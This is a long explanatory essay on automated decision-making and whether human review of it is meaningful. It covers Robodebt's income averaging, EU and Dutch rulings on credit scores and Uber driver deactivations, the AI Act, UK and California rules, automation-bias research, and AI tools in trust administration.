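The figures in the first row count different things, though they are often quoted together. The first is the number of files officers investigated, and the second is the number of letters the department sent from September 2016 asking people to explain a discrepancy. Not every letter led to a debt, so it is fairer to compare the old reviews with the debts themselves. By 27 January 2017, less than five months after the full launch, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, about five times the number of files officers used to review in a year.

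The plan was impractical if officers had to check each case. At 20,000 cases a year, they would have needed 43 years to get through the 866,857 possible overpayments the government wanted to pursue from just three tax years. Officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. So the department stopped checking just as it moved on to cases where a discrepancy was less likely to mean a large overpayment.

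### How averaging created debts

Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the next 13 on benefits, correctly reporting zero earnings each fortnight. His tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and attributes earnings of A$500 to every fortnight, including the 13 when he had no work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A person with no earnings gets A$550, and one who earns A$500 gets A$350. The program calculates that the department overpaid the man by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. With the 10% penalty that the department added, he is billed A$2,860, although he owes nothing.

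More generally, let *b*(*x*) be the benefit for someone who earns *x* in a fortnight, and let *Y* be the person's earnings for the year. Then:

alleged debt = sum, over the fortnights on benefits, of *b*(reported earnings) − *b*(*Y*/26)

The true debt is calculated using the person's actual earnings for each fortnight instead of *Y*/26. The averaged debt is sure to match it only if the person earned the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits don't, because they claim when they have little or no work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, notes on Austaxpolicy that averaging is particularly unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

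The result could also depend on the dates the employer reported. If the man's employer had reported that he worked for only the first half of the year, the program would have spread the A$13,000 over 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the tax year.

The rule was simple enough for anyone to check with a pocket calculator, so the failure didn't depend on AI. A more advanced program couldn't have fixed it with the same data. If a second man had earned A$500 every fortnight of the year and reported zero while he was on benefits, he really would have owed A$2,600, but his annual total and his reports to the department would have been identical to the first man's. No program could tell the two men apart from those records, but an officer could by asking the employer for payslips.

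IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as writing that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm". Removing the officers' investigations was a key factor, but having an employee handle each case wouldn't have been enough to prevent the harm. In the manual version of the scheme that the department ran in 2015, staff still relied on the annual figures if a person didn't respond. They had no better evidence than the program used, much like the Cigna doctors who saw only billing codes.

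Officers reading the files would probably have caught some of the program's other faults. When an employer's name differed between the two sets of records, the program sometimes counted the same earnings twice. It also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. The department launched the full system without properly evaluating the earlier versions, and it had put off testing the screens with users until 2017.

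### Making the recipient do the checking

With the officers gone, a wrong debt would usually stand unless the person accused of owing it could disprove it. They first had to receive the letter, but the department was writing about benefits from years earlier, to old addresses or through online accounts people might no longer use. Then they had to find evidence of what they had earned each fortnight, although the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months and some of their employers had since gone out of business. Finally, they had to upload the evidence to a website that sometimes stopped working.

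The department made it hard to get help. It left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told officers to send callers back to the website. People who did reply could still end up with a false debt. Some confirmed the employer's figure online because it was correct for the year, but were not warned that the program would average it. The man in the example would be billed A$2,860 after truthfully confirming that he had earned A$13,000.

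The department had good reason to expect that people with false debts would catch few of the program's errors. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch. If people with false debts responded at that rate, and half of those who responded proved what they had earned, they would catch 20% of the errors. Even if everyone who responded succeeded, they would catch only 40%. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online system had debts based on averaging.

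The department said it averaged income only when people hadn't taken the chance to provide better information. Asking people first is reasonable, because they may be able to explain a discrepancy quickly. But silence is weak evidence that somebody owes money, especially if the letter went to an old address. The department already held the person's own fortnightly reports from the time, and it had legal powers to get better records from employers. It chose instead to replace the fortnightly reports with an average that it knew might be wrong.

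Once the program had raised a debt, it became final if the person did nothing. The department could take repayments out of a person's current benefits or seize their tax refund, as Michigan's unemployment agency did. It also used debt collectors, and some people first learned of their debt from a collector.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

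Eleven days later, officials had a draft proposal for Cabinet that said no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would keep assessing income the same way. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal in March 2015. New legislation would have meant asking parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had already received benefits, and the Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition.

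Soon after the full launch, in December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of stories of false debts, including a report of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organizations, wrote to the minister for human services to explain what was wrong with averaging. Ministers insisted in response that the system hadn't changed and that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who didn't deserve it. If the government assumes that people who complain are trying to keep money they owe, even many accurate complaints won't persuade it that the program is wrong.

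The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, then opened an inquiry. Social Services first provided a new opinion from one of its in-house lawyers, which said Human Services could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion. They said Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the figures, although the plan had always included this.

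In April 2017, the Ombudsman criticized technical problems but reported that the program's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report to anyone who questioned the scheme, as independent proof that averaging was lawful, although the Ombudsman had relied on the departments' own account of whether it was.

Some people got their debts cancelled by appealing to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In a number of cases, its members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. Human Services followed each ruling for the person who had appealed but kept using averaging for everyone else. It could have appealed, which might have settled the question at a higher level. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, so people who got debt notices had no easy way to find out that others had already won the same argument. The Royal Commission into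 the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing important decisions of this kind.

In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that the department couldn't lawfully use averaged tax data to determine a person's benefits. Nobody finalized the draft or acted on it. The inquiry recommended that departments either finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

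Two cases in the Federal Court ended the practice. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers warned in March 2019 that averaging couldn't establish the debt. Rather than argue the point and receive a ruling, Human Services used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping this would end the case. It also asked the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, who advised in September that an annual income figure could not prove a debt by itself. The department would also need evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had given.

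The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income couldn't establish that a debt existed. In November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on that basis alone. Until then, it could drop individual debts when people challenged them and keep collecting the rest, but a court ruling on averaging threatened every debt based on it.

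### Refunds and compensation

In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. About 381,000 people got back A$746 million, or nearly A$2,000 each on average, and the government wrote off another A$1.751 billion. Some of these people may have been overpaid benefits, but the program's output couldn't show which of them had been or how much they owed.

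The government also settled a class action for A$112 million. Lawyers successfully challenged that settlement after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, or an average of about A$3,800 each. The two settlements total about A$660 million, not counting the refunds or the cost of running the scheme. The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

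The compensation might have counted as income and reduced some people's current benefits, so Parliament passed a bill in September 2026 to exempt the payments, as recorded in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The government planned to pay people before the end of the year, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

### Who was responsible?

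Before Robodebt, an officer had investigated each debt and could explain why the department thought a person owed money. Under Robodebt, there was often no such officer, and the notices didn't explain the calculation.

Responsibility for the averaging rule was spread so widely that almost everyone could say somebody else was responsible. Ministers could say they had relied on their departments to get the law right. Human Services ran the program, but Social Services was responsible for the policy. Social Services assured the Ombudsman that Human Services had dealt with its legal concerns, and ministers then relied on the Ombudsman. Front-line staff could see the errors but couldn't change the rule. One of them, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns inside her department in 2017, but the scheme continued for another two years.

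The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved in the 2015 proposal believed it no longer needed new legislation, so this was more than a misunderstanding in which everybody assumed somebody else had checked. In a sealed chapter, it made findings against six people and referred them to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption commission declined to investigate in 2024, but reconsidered after its inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest.

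The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The commission didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence, and key admissions they and others had made to its investigators couldn't be used in a criminal trial.

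Some of the people who relied on others had been given false information, which partly excuses them. These findings also show how fragile the checks were. Withnell misled the department whose lawyers had objected to averaging, and Wilson misled the outside body investigating whether averaging was lawful. Both organizations could have asked for a worked example of a debt, which would have exposed the problem whatever officials said.

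An official who carelessly assumes that a colleague has checked the law may not be corrupt, so a corruption inquiry can leave much of the responsibility unassigned. A separate investigation by the Australian Public Service Commission ended in 2024 with fines and demotions but no dismissals. By then some of the senior officials involved had left the public service. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had recommended changing the law to make clear that the public service commissioner can investigate former agency heads, and to allow disciplinary findings against them.

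## What the law counts as a human decision

The Federal Court's ruling on Robodebt was about averaging, not the missing officers. Under EU law, it does matter whether a person took part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

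There are three exceptions. An organisation may let a program decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

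An organisation can avoid all this if the decision isn't "solely" automated, so it has a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer does nothing. Suppose a bank gets 100,000 loan applications a year and pays its staff €40 an hour. Review costs about €1.3 million a year if they spend 20 minutes on each application, and about €11,000 if they spend ten seconds. If the law treats both as human decisions, the bank would much rather pay €11,000.

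European regulators anticipated this problem. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that their guidelines require more than symbolic involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But a rejected applicant, unlike the bank, doesn't know how long staff spend on each file, which makes it hard to tell whether their involvement was more than symbolic.

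### When a score is already the decision

The program and the reviewer may belong to different organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks and other businesses a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after getting a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

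The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. SCHUFA's program produced that probability automatically. As for the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in "almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

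Otherwise, OQ couldn't have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one because its score wouldn't have counted as a decision, and the lender couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. So where lenders rely this heavily on SCHUFA's scores, the scoring is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covers it.

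Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the outcome depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The same score could count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another, and SCHUFA may not know which applies.

An overall agreement rate won't settle this either. Suppose two banks each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of them with low scores. The first refuses all 100 and also 20 applicants with good scores. The second refuses 80 of the low scorers and nobody else. Both banks agree with the program 98% of the time, but a low score always leads to refusal at the first bank, compared with 80% of the time at the second. The American judges who overrode their risk scores followed them in far fewer than "almost all cases".

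OQ didn't have to show that the lender's staff had been careless. If a score is accurate, a conscientious loan officer will also refuse most people with low scores, and the score still counts as a decision because of its effect on them. That makes the rule easier to use than one that requires proof that the review was a sham. However, the court worried about a gap in protection because three parties were involved, and the one that produced the score was not the one that refused the loan. When a company's staff check its own program, a court has to look at what the staff did.

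### What made Uber's reviewers symbolic

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software had flagged them using dozens of rules, and Uber said members of its risk team then investigated. Uber's procedure required two employees to agree before deactivating an account. A district court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

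On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that under Uber's protocols, the team was supposed to look at facts beyond the software's output, but Uber didn't explain how people had influenced these particular decisions. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Uber also gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court concluded that Uber hadn't shown that the review was much more than symbolic. It found real human involvement plausible for the fourth driver because Uber had interviewed that driver before deactivating the account.

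Looking for an interview makes sense, because the reviewer can learn something from it that isn't in the program's data. A driver accused of taking detours to inflate fares might explain that the police had closed a road. But an interviewer who has already decided won't change their mind, and a reviewer with traffic records could find out about the closed road without an interview.

Requiring the second employee to agree adds less protection than it seems to. If two people each catch half of the false accusations independently, and both must agree to deactivate an account, a quarter of the false accusations still lead to deactivation. If both look at the same screen and trust the same software, they will tend to miss the same ones, and the share could be close to half.

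The ruling helps drivers most by requiring Uber to produce evidence of the review. Drivers can't see what happens in an office in Kraków, so a rule that made them prove nobody had read their files would be almost useless to them.

In two other cases decided the same day, drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, asked how the companies' programs matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated how likely a driver was to be committing fraud. The court granted most of their requests. It held that trade secrecy didn't justify withholding everything, and that the information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision.

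But the court held that this right to information covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this because a program can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and notes that Austria's regulator had read the right more broadly in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds reviewers avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain its program. A driver who suspects that a reviewer just copied the program's output has no right under this provision to learn how the program produced it.

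Companies can now face very large fines for having no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending or deactivating drivers over suspected fraud and low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked with the Dutch one, says the process had no human intervention. Uber plans to appeal. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

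A fine of this size should persuade many companies to hire reviewers, but whether those reviewers read anything will depend on courts and regulators continuing to ask for evidence, as the appeal court did.

Some decisions are made too fast for a person to review properly. In the collective action *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, published by Rechtspraak, a foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay for each ride and choosing which driver is offered it. Nobody could study each offer while a passenger waits, and a person who approved thousands of offers an hour would not really be reviewing them. If the foundation wins, Uber will therefore need a valid exception or a different system.

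### What the AI Act asks of developers and employers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids part of this problem. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness, even when a person makes the final decision, so a bank can't exempt its credit-scoring program by adding a loan officer.

Article 14 applies mainly to the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two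 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 is one of the few legal provisions that name automation bias, but awareness of the bias offers little protection if, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, training can't prevent it. A developer might meet the awareness requirement with a good manual and an on-screen warning. Neither article requires anyone to show that reviewers catch a certain share of the program's errors.

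The Act also divides duties awkwardly between the developer and the employer. The developer may know how often the program is wrong, but the employer sets the reviewer's caseload and may not know what the program's mistakes look like. An employer that gives each reviewer 300 files a day can make a well-designed screen useless. "Necessary support" could be read to include enough time, but the Act doesn't say how much.

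These duties don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. Most of the high-risk duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide rule on whether a person must take part in a decision like OQ's.

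### The British and Californian tests

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). The government can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of cases.

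California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in 2025. They cover significant decisions about loans, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses already using automated systems for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules are the most specific of the three about what a reviewer must do.

| | What counts as human involvement | If there is none |
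|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | More than symbolic involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision | Forbidden unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows it |
| UK, 2025 Act | "Meaningful" involvement, considering the role of profiling | Generally allowed if people are told, can give their side, get a person to intervene and contest the decision; stricter for sensitive data |
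| California | The reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | Notice before use, information on request and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |

The British law gives companies less reason to fake a review, because they can often let the program decide as long as they offer the safeguards. But more people will then get a decision no human has looked at, and will have to ask for a human review. Many may never ask, as with Cigna's denials. A company can still avoid offering the safeguards if it persuades a regulator that its reviewers are meaningfully involved.

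California's requirement that reviewers analyse other relevant information addresses a weakness seen in several experiments and at Cigna, where reviewers saw only what the program had used. Someone who signs a batch of rejections unread would clearly fail this test. But California's regulator dropped an earlier draft that also covered programs that "substantially facilitate" a human decision. A program would now probably fall outside the rules if a reviewer reads every file, even if the reviewer almost always defers to its score. Under the SCHUFA judgment, that score could still count as a decision.

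All three tests cover what reviewers do or can do, not how often they are right. The American health-insurance laws have the same limitation. A reviewer could meet every condition in California's definition and still catch almost none of the system's errors.

### Professionals who followed fair and unfair programs alike

Researchers at the European Commission tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the harms the AI Act is meant to reduce. In their experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some got recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, some from an AI not designed to be fair, and others got none.

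EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but people's own biases still affected those decisions. The summary supports the claim that reviewers failed to filter out the unfair advice, but it doesn't give the size of these effects, so it doesn't show how much discrimination resulted.

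A simple model shows why this pattern is bad news for oversight. Let *p* be the share of decisions in which reviewers follow the program. Measure bias as the gap, in percentage points, between how often men and equally qualified women are selected. If reviewers are equally ready to follow any recommendation, then:

bias in final decisions = *p* × program's bias + (1 − *p*) × reviewers' own bias

Suppose reviewers follow the program 70% of the time and have a gap of 5 points when they choose for themselves. If the program's gap is 20 points, the final gap is 15.5 points, about three times what it would be if the reviewers worked alone. If the program is perfectly fair, the final gap is 1.5 points. This invented example illustrates that fixing the program can do far more good than adding reviewers who can't tell a fair program from an unfair one.

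Even reviewers who care about fairness may be unable to tell whether a program is biased. Discrimination often shows up only across many decisions, while a reviewer sees one at a time. Suppose a fair program recommends women half the time and a biased one recommends them 40% of the time. In 20 recommendations, the biased program will on average pick eight women instead of ten. But a fair program would pick eight or fewer about a quarter of the time, so a reviewer would have little reason to conclude from the shortfall that the program was biased. Someone with access to thousands of its recommendations could easily see the difference.

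Lack of information was only part of the problem. In interviews and workshops after the experiment, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer, for example, might notice that a program treats women unfairly but follow it anyway because they believe the bank wants them to. The researchers concluded that people need clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

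### Four conditions for a reviewer to matter

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses this experiment to argue that a reviewer's motives matter as well as their powers. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a practical way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the program's output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job, such as wanting the decision to be fair.

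These conditions help explain why different reviewers failed. Cigna's doctors allegedly lacked information about the patients, while UnitedHealth's staff allegedly weren't free to disagree with the program. The professionals in Italy and Germany could override the AI, but some didn't see fairness as their priority.

The EDPS also describes a Polish program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers at job centres could change the result. But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. None of these obstacles would have mattered under a law that required only that advisers have the formal power to change the result.

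The legal tests cover the first three conditions better than the fourth. Article 14 requires developers to give reviewers the means to intervene and the information to understand the program, while Article 26 and California's rules require reviewers to have authority. None directly forbids an employer from rewarding reviewers for agreeing with the program or closing files quickly. A regulator might argue that a reviewer who risks a bad appraisal for every override lacks real authority, but to show this the regulator would have to look at the employer's targets and appraisals as well as the job description.

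The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, protecting them from retaliation for overrides, and training them with examples of the program's failures. It also argues that where people rely heavily on a program's recommendations, an organisation should presume that the decision is automated. These recommendations are advice on good practice, not an interpretation of the law. If courts adopted the presumption, it would extend the logic of the SCHUFA judgment to companies that review their own programs' output, and would remove much of the benefit of hiring a token reviewer.

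### Do oversight rules make bad programs acceptable?

Ben Green thinks requiring human oversight is the wrong approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty programs look safe enough to use. An agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable program can keep it by promising that a person will make the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the program can blame that person.

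In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing even though the score's developer kept the method secret. The court reasoned partly that judges were free to disagree with the score and weigh other information. If judges can't reliably tell when a score is wrong, that freedom protects defendants less than the court supposed.

Green would require an agency, before adopting a program, to show that using one is appropriate for this kind of decision and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Before the program determined anyone's support, the Polish job centres might have had to test whether advisers with normal workloads could spot people in the wrong group.

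Green's argument about ability is only partly convincing, because the evidence varies so much between tasks. Doctors in the simulated intensive care ward stopped most unsafe doses, and people improved the program's results at identifying birds. Abolishing human review because it fails on average would also remove it where it works.

Review can also do some good without improving accuracy. Its cost limits how many people an agency can accuse, as it did in Australia before Robodebt. A requirement for human involvement also gives people a right they can enforce. The three Uber drivers won because the law required more than a symbolic review. They didn't have to prove that the fraud software was inaccurate, which would have been extremely hard without seeing how it worked.

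These are good reasons to keep the requirement, but they don't answer the objection that it makes bad programs acceptable. The best answer would be to stop treating a reviewer as a substitute for a good program. A regulator could require evidence that the program is accurate and fair enough by itself, and separately require a person who can hear the applicant's side and correct mistakes. The EDPS similarly warns against using human oversight to justify deploying a defective program.

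A weakness of Green's proposal is that the agency seeking approval supplies much of the evidence and may mislead the people who decide, as officials did with Robodebt. The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux that would help by designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken or self-interested. Organisations would have to justify their programs in detailed reports, rotate overseers, involve more than one person in decisions and publish tests of how well the oversight works. People affected could also challenge a program in court, where a judge can demand documents that officials would rather not hand over.

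## How one person could administer thousands of trusts

A trust always has a person or company in charge, so nobody has to add a human the way a bank adds a loan officer to its credit-scoring program. But software can do so much of the work that the person in charge does little except approve it.

To set up a trust, a settlor hands property to a trustee, who manages it for a beneficiary. Suppose a grandmother leaves $400,000 in trust for her grandson Daniel. She names a local trust company as trustee and tells it to spend the money on his health and education, as it thinks best, until he turns 30. This is a discretionary trust, because the trustee decides when to pay and how much.

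### What a trustee does in a year

The trustee has to keep the $400,000 invested. Guernsey is a Channel Island with many trust companies. Its Financial Services Commission expects trustees who hire an investment manager to review the results at least quarterly in most cases (*Fiduciary Decision Making in Respect of Assets Under Trust*, 2015). The trustee remains responsible for the work it outsources.

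It also has to decide what to pay out. If Daniel asks for $15,000 for a carpentry course, the trustee has to work out whether this counts as education, whether the course is any good, and whether enough will be left if he later wants to go to university. If he then asks for a van to get to the course, the decision gets harder.

The rest is mostly paperwork, with the trustee keeping accounts, filing tax returns and telling Daniel what he is entitled to know. A death in the family, a new tax law or a crash in the value of an investment may call for a new plan. The Guernsey Financial Services Commission praised the practice of writing a yearly note on each trust, covering the family, the assets, the settlor's wishes and the main events of the year. In the US, the FDIC, a bank regulator, says banks should review every trust account at least once each calendar year. If the bank has discretion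 over the account, the review should generally cover whether the investments are suitable and how the bank has run the account.

### How many trusts an employee handles now

There seems to be no reliable published count of trusts per trust officer. The nearest figure comes from Jersey, another Channel Island, where trust companies had about 66,000 client relationships and 5,681 employees in 2024, according to the Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Trust company business sector* (2025). That is about 12 clients per employee. Slightly under half of the clients are trusts, and most of the others are companies. An officer who runs trusts probably has more than 12 clients, because the employee count includes compliance staff and others who don't run any. The clients also have roughly £20 million each on average, and a trust that owns companies and buildings takes more work than Daniel's.

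The US government already manages trust money in bulk. The Bureau of Trust Funds Administration looks after $8.8 billion for Native American tribes and individuals, much of it income from land, such as grazing leases and oil royalties. Its *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists over 414,000 individual accounts and 4,300 tribal ones.

| | Accounts or clients | Employees | Per employee |
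|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey trust companies, 2024 | 66,000 | 5,681 | about 12 |
| US bureau, 2026 budget | about 418,000 | 403 | about 1,040 |
| US bureau, 2027 request | about 418,000 | 335 | about 1,250 |

The number of accounts per employee is rising. In its *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), the bureau had planned for 444 employees, or about 935 accounts each. Few of these employees deal with account holders in person. Project 1492's *Individual Indian Monies Statement of Account* gives an older count of 52 Fiduciary Trust Officers, the main contacts for beneficiaries. If there were still 52, each would have about 8,000 of today's accounts, but the number of officers may have changed.

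So one person can look after thousands of accounts, but these accounts require far less judgment than a discretionary trust. The bureau mostly collects money, invests it and pays it to its owner, without having to decide whether a carpentry course counts as education.

The bureau also saves work by skipping some checks on small sums. It doesn't have to send a quarterly statement for an account that holds $15 or less and has had no activity for 15 months. It doesn't have to reconcile certain temporary accounts holding less than $500 unless someone proves they own the money. Skipping a check is sensible when it would cost more than the sum at stake. But a private trustee could use the same reasoning to stop checking small trusts, even if the beneficiaries have nothing else to live on.

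Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes at this scale. The bureau aims to enter 99.7% of the financial information in accounts correctly the first time. It expects to process over 350,000 account maintenance transactions in 2027, and if the same rate applied to those, about 1,050 would be wrong at first. Congress requires an independent audit of the trust funds every year, and account holders have 60 days to challenge a statement. These outside checks are warranted. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes federal mismanagement of these accounts in the 20th century, and in March 2026 there were 28 pending lawsuits over the government's duties as trustee that involved or could involve the bureau.

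### What trust software does and what is only planned

The software that private trustees can buy today mostly reads documents. In May 2026, ProTrustee launched a program that reads a trust's documents, suggests entries for blank fields in the account summary and answers the trustee's questions. A person has to review each suggestion before the program saves it. At the launch, the company said it planned to add agents later that summer to help carry out tasks.

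The time savings could be large even without agents. If a person needs five hours to read the documents for one trust, reading them for 5,000 trusts would take about 14 years of full-time work. Corpus' *Trust administration that scales* advertises AI as a way to avoid hiring more staff for every new group of trusts.

A trustee who relies on the program's summary will also rely on any mistakes in it. If the program leaves out the sentence that lets the trustee pay for Daniel's health care, every later decision may be based on the wrong rules, including those a person makes carefully.

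### An AI trained on the settlor

The document leaves some questions open, because the grandmother couldn't foresee everything Daniel might ask for. Courts have had to guess what dead settlors would have wanted. Beryl Buck left a fortune to the needy of one California county, and it grew so much that the trustees considered helping people in other counties. Joseph Pulitzer told his family to preserve his newspaper, *The World*, for higher motives than profit, but it began to lose money after he died.

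In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, Murphy (2025) uses these cases to explain why a "settlor-trained" AI is appealing. It would answer such questions the way the settlor would have. Murphy and David Hirsch, both lawyers at McGuireWoods, had described the idea in a May 2025 magazine article.

Lawyers had proposed something similar in 2012. According to *Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee* in Trusts & Estates, they wanted to collect data on clients by giving them inkblot tests and personality questionnaires and observing their daily behaviour. Murphy and Hirsch would instead use material people already produce, such as emails, texts, social media posts and journals. The grandmother could also answer questions about invented cases, such as whether she would pay for a grandchild's wedding.

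The program couldn't be the trustee itself, because in most American states only individuals and certain organisations, such as banks, can be trustees. Murphy and Hirsch suggest making a limited liability company (LLC) the trustee. A human would manage the LLC, and its operating agreement, the contract that sets its internal rules, could require the manager to follow the program's directions. When Daniel asked for $15,000, the manager would enter his request into the program and carry out its answer.

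Murphy describes the manager as a safeguard against errors and hallucinations, false statements that an AI presents as fact. But if the manager must follow every direction, their catch rate is zero, however carefully they read. The agreement could let the manager refuse obvious mistakes, such as a payment of $150,000 when Daniel asked for $15,000. But if the program turns down the carpentry course, the manager can only ask what the grandmother would have said, and the program is supposed to be the best evidence of that. UnitedHealth's staff allegedly risked their jobs by disagreeing with a program, and this manager could be breaking a contract by doing so.

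The LLC is only one of several arrangements. At one end of the range that Murphy and Hirsch describe, the program gives advice, and at the other it makes most of the decisions:

| The program's role | Who decides on Daniel's request |
|---|---|
| Adviser to a human trustee | The trustee, who can ignore the advice |
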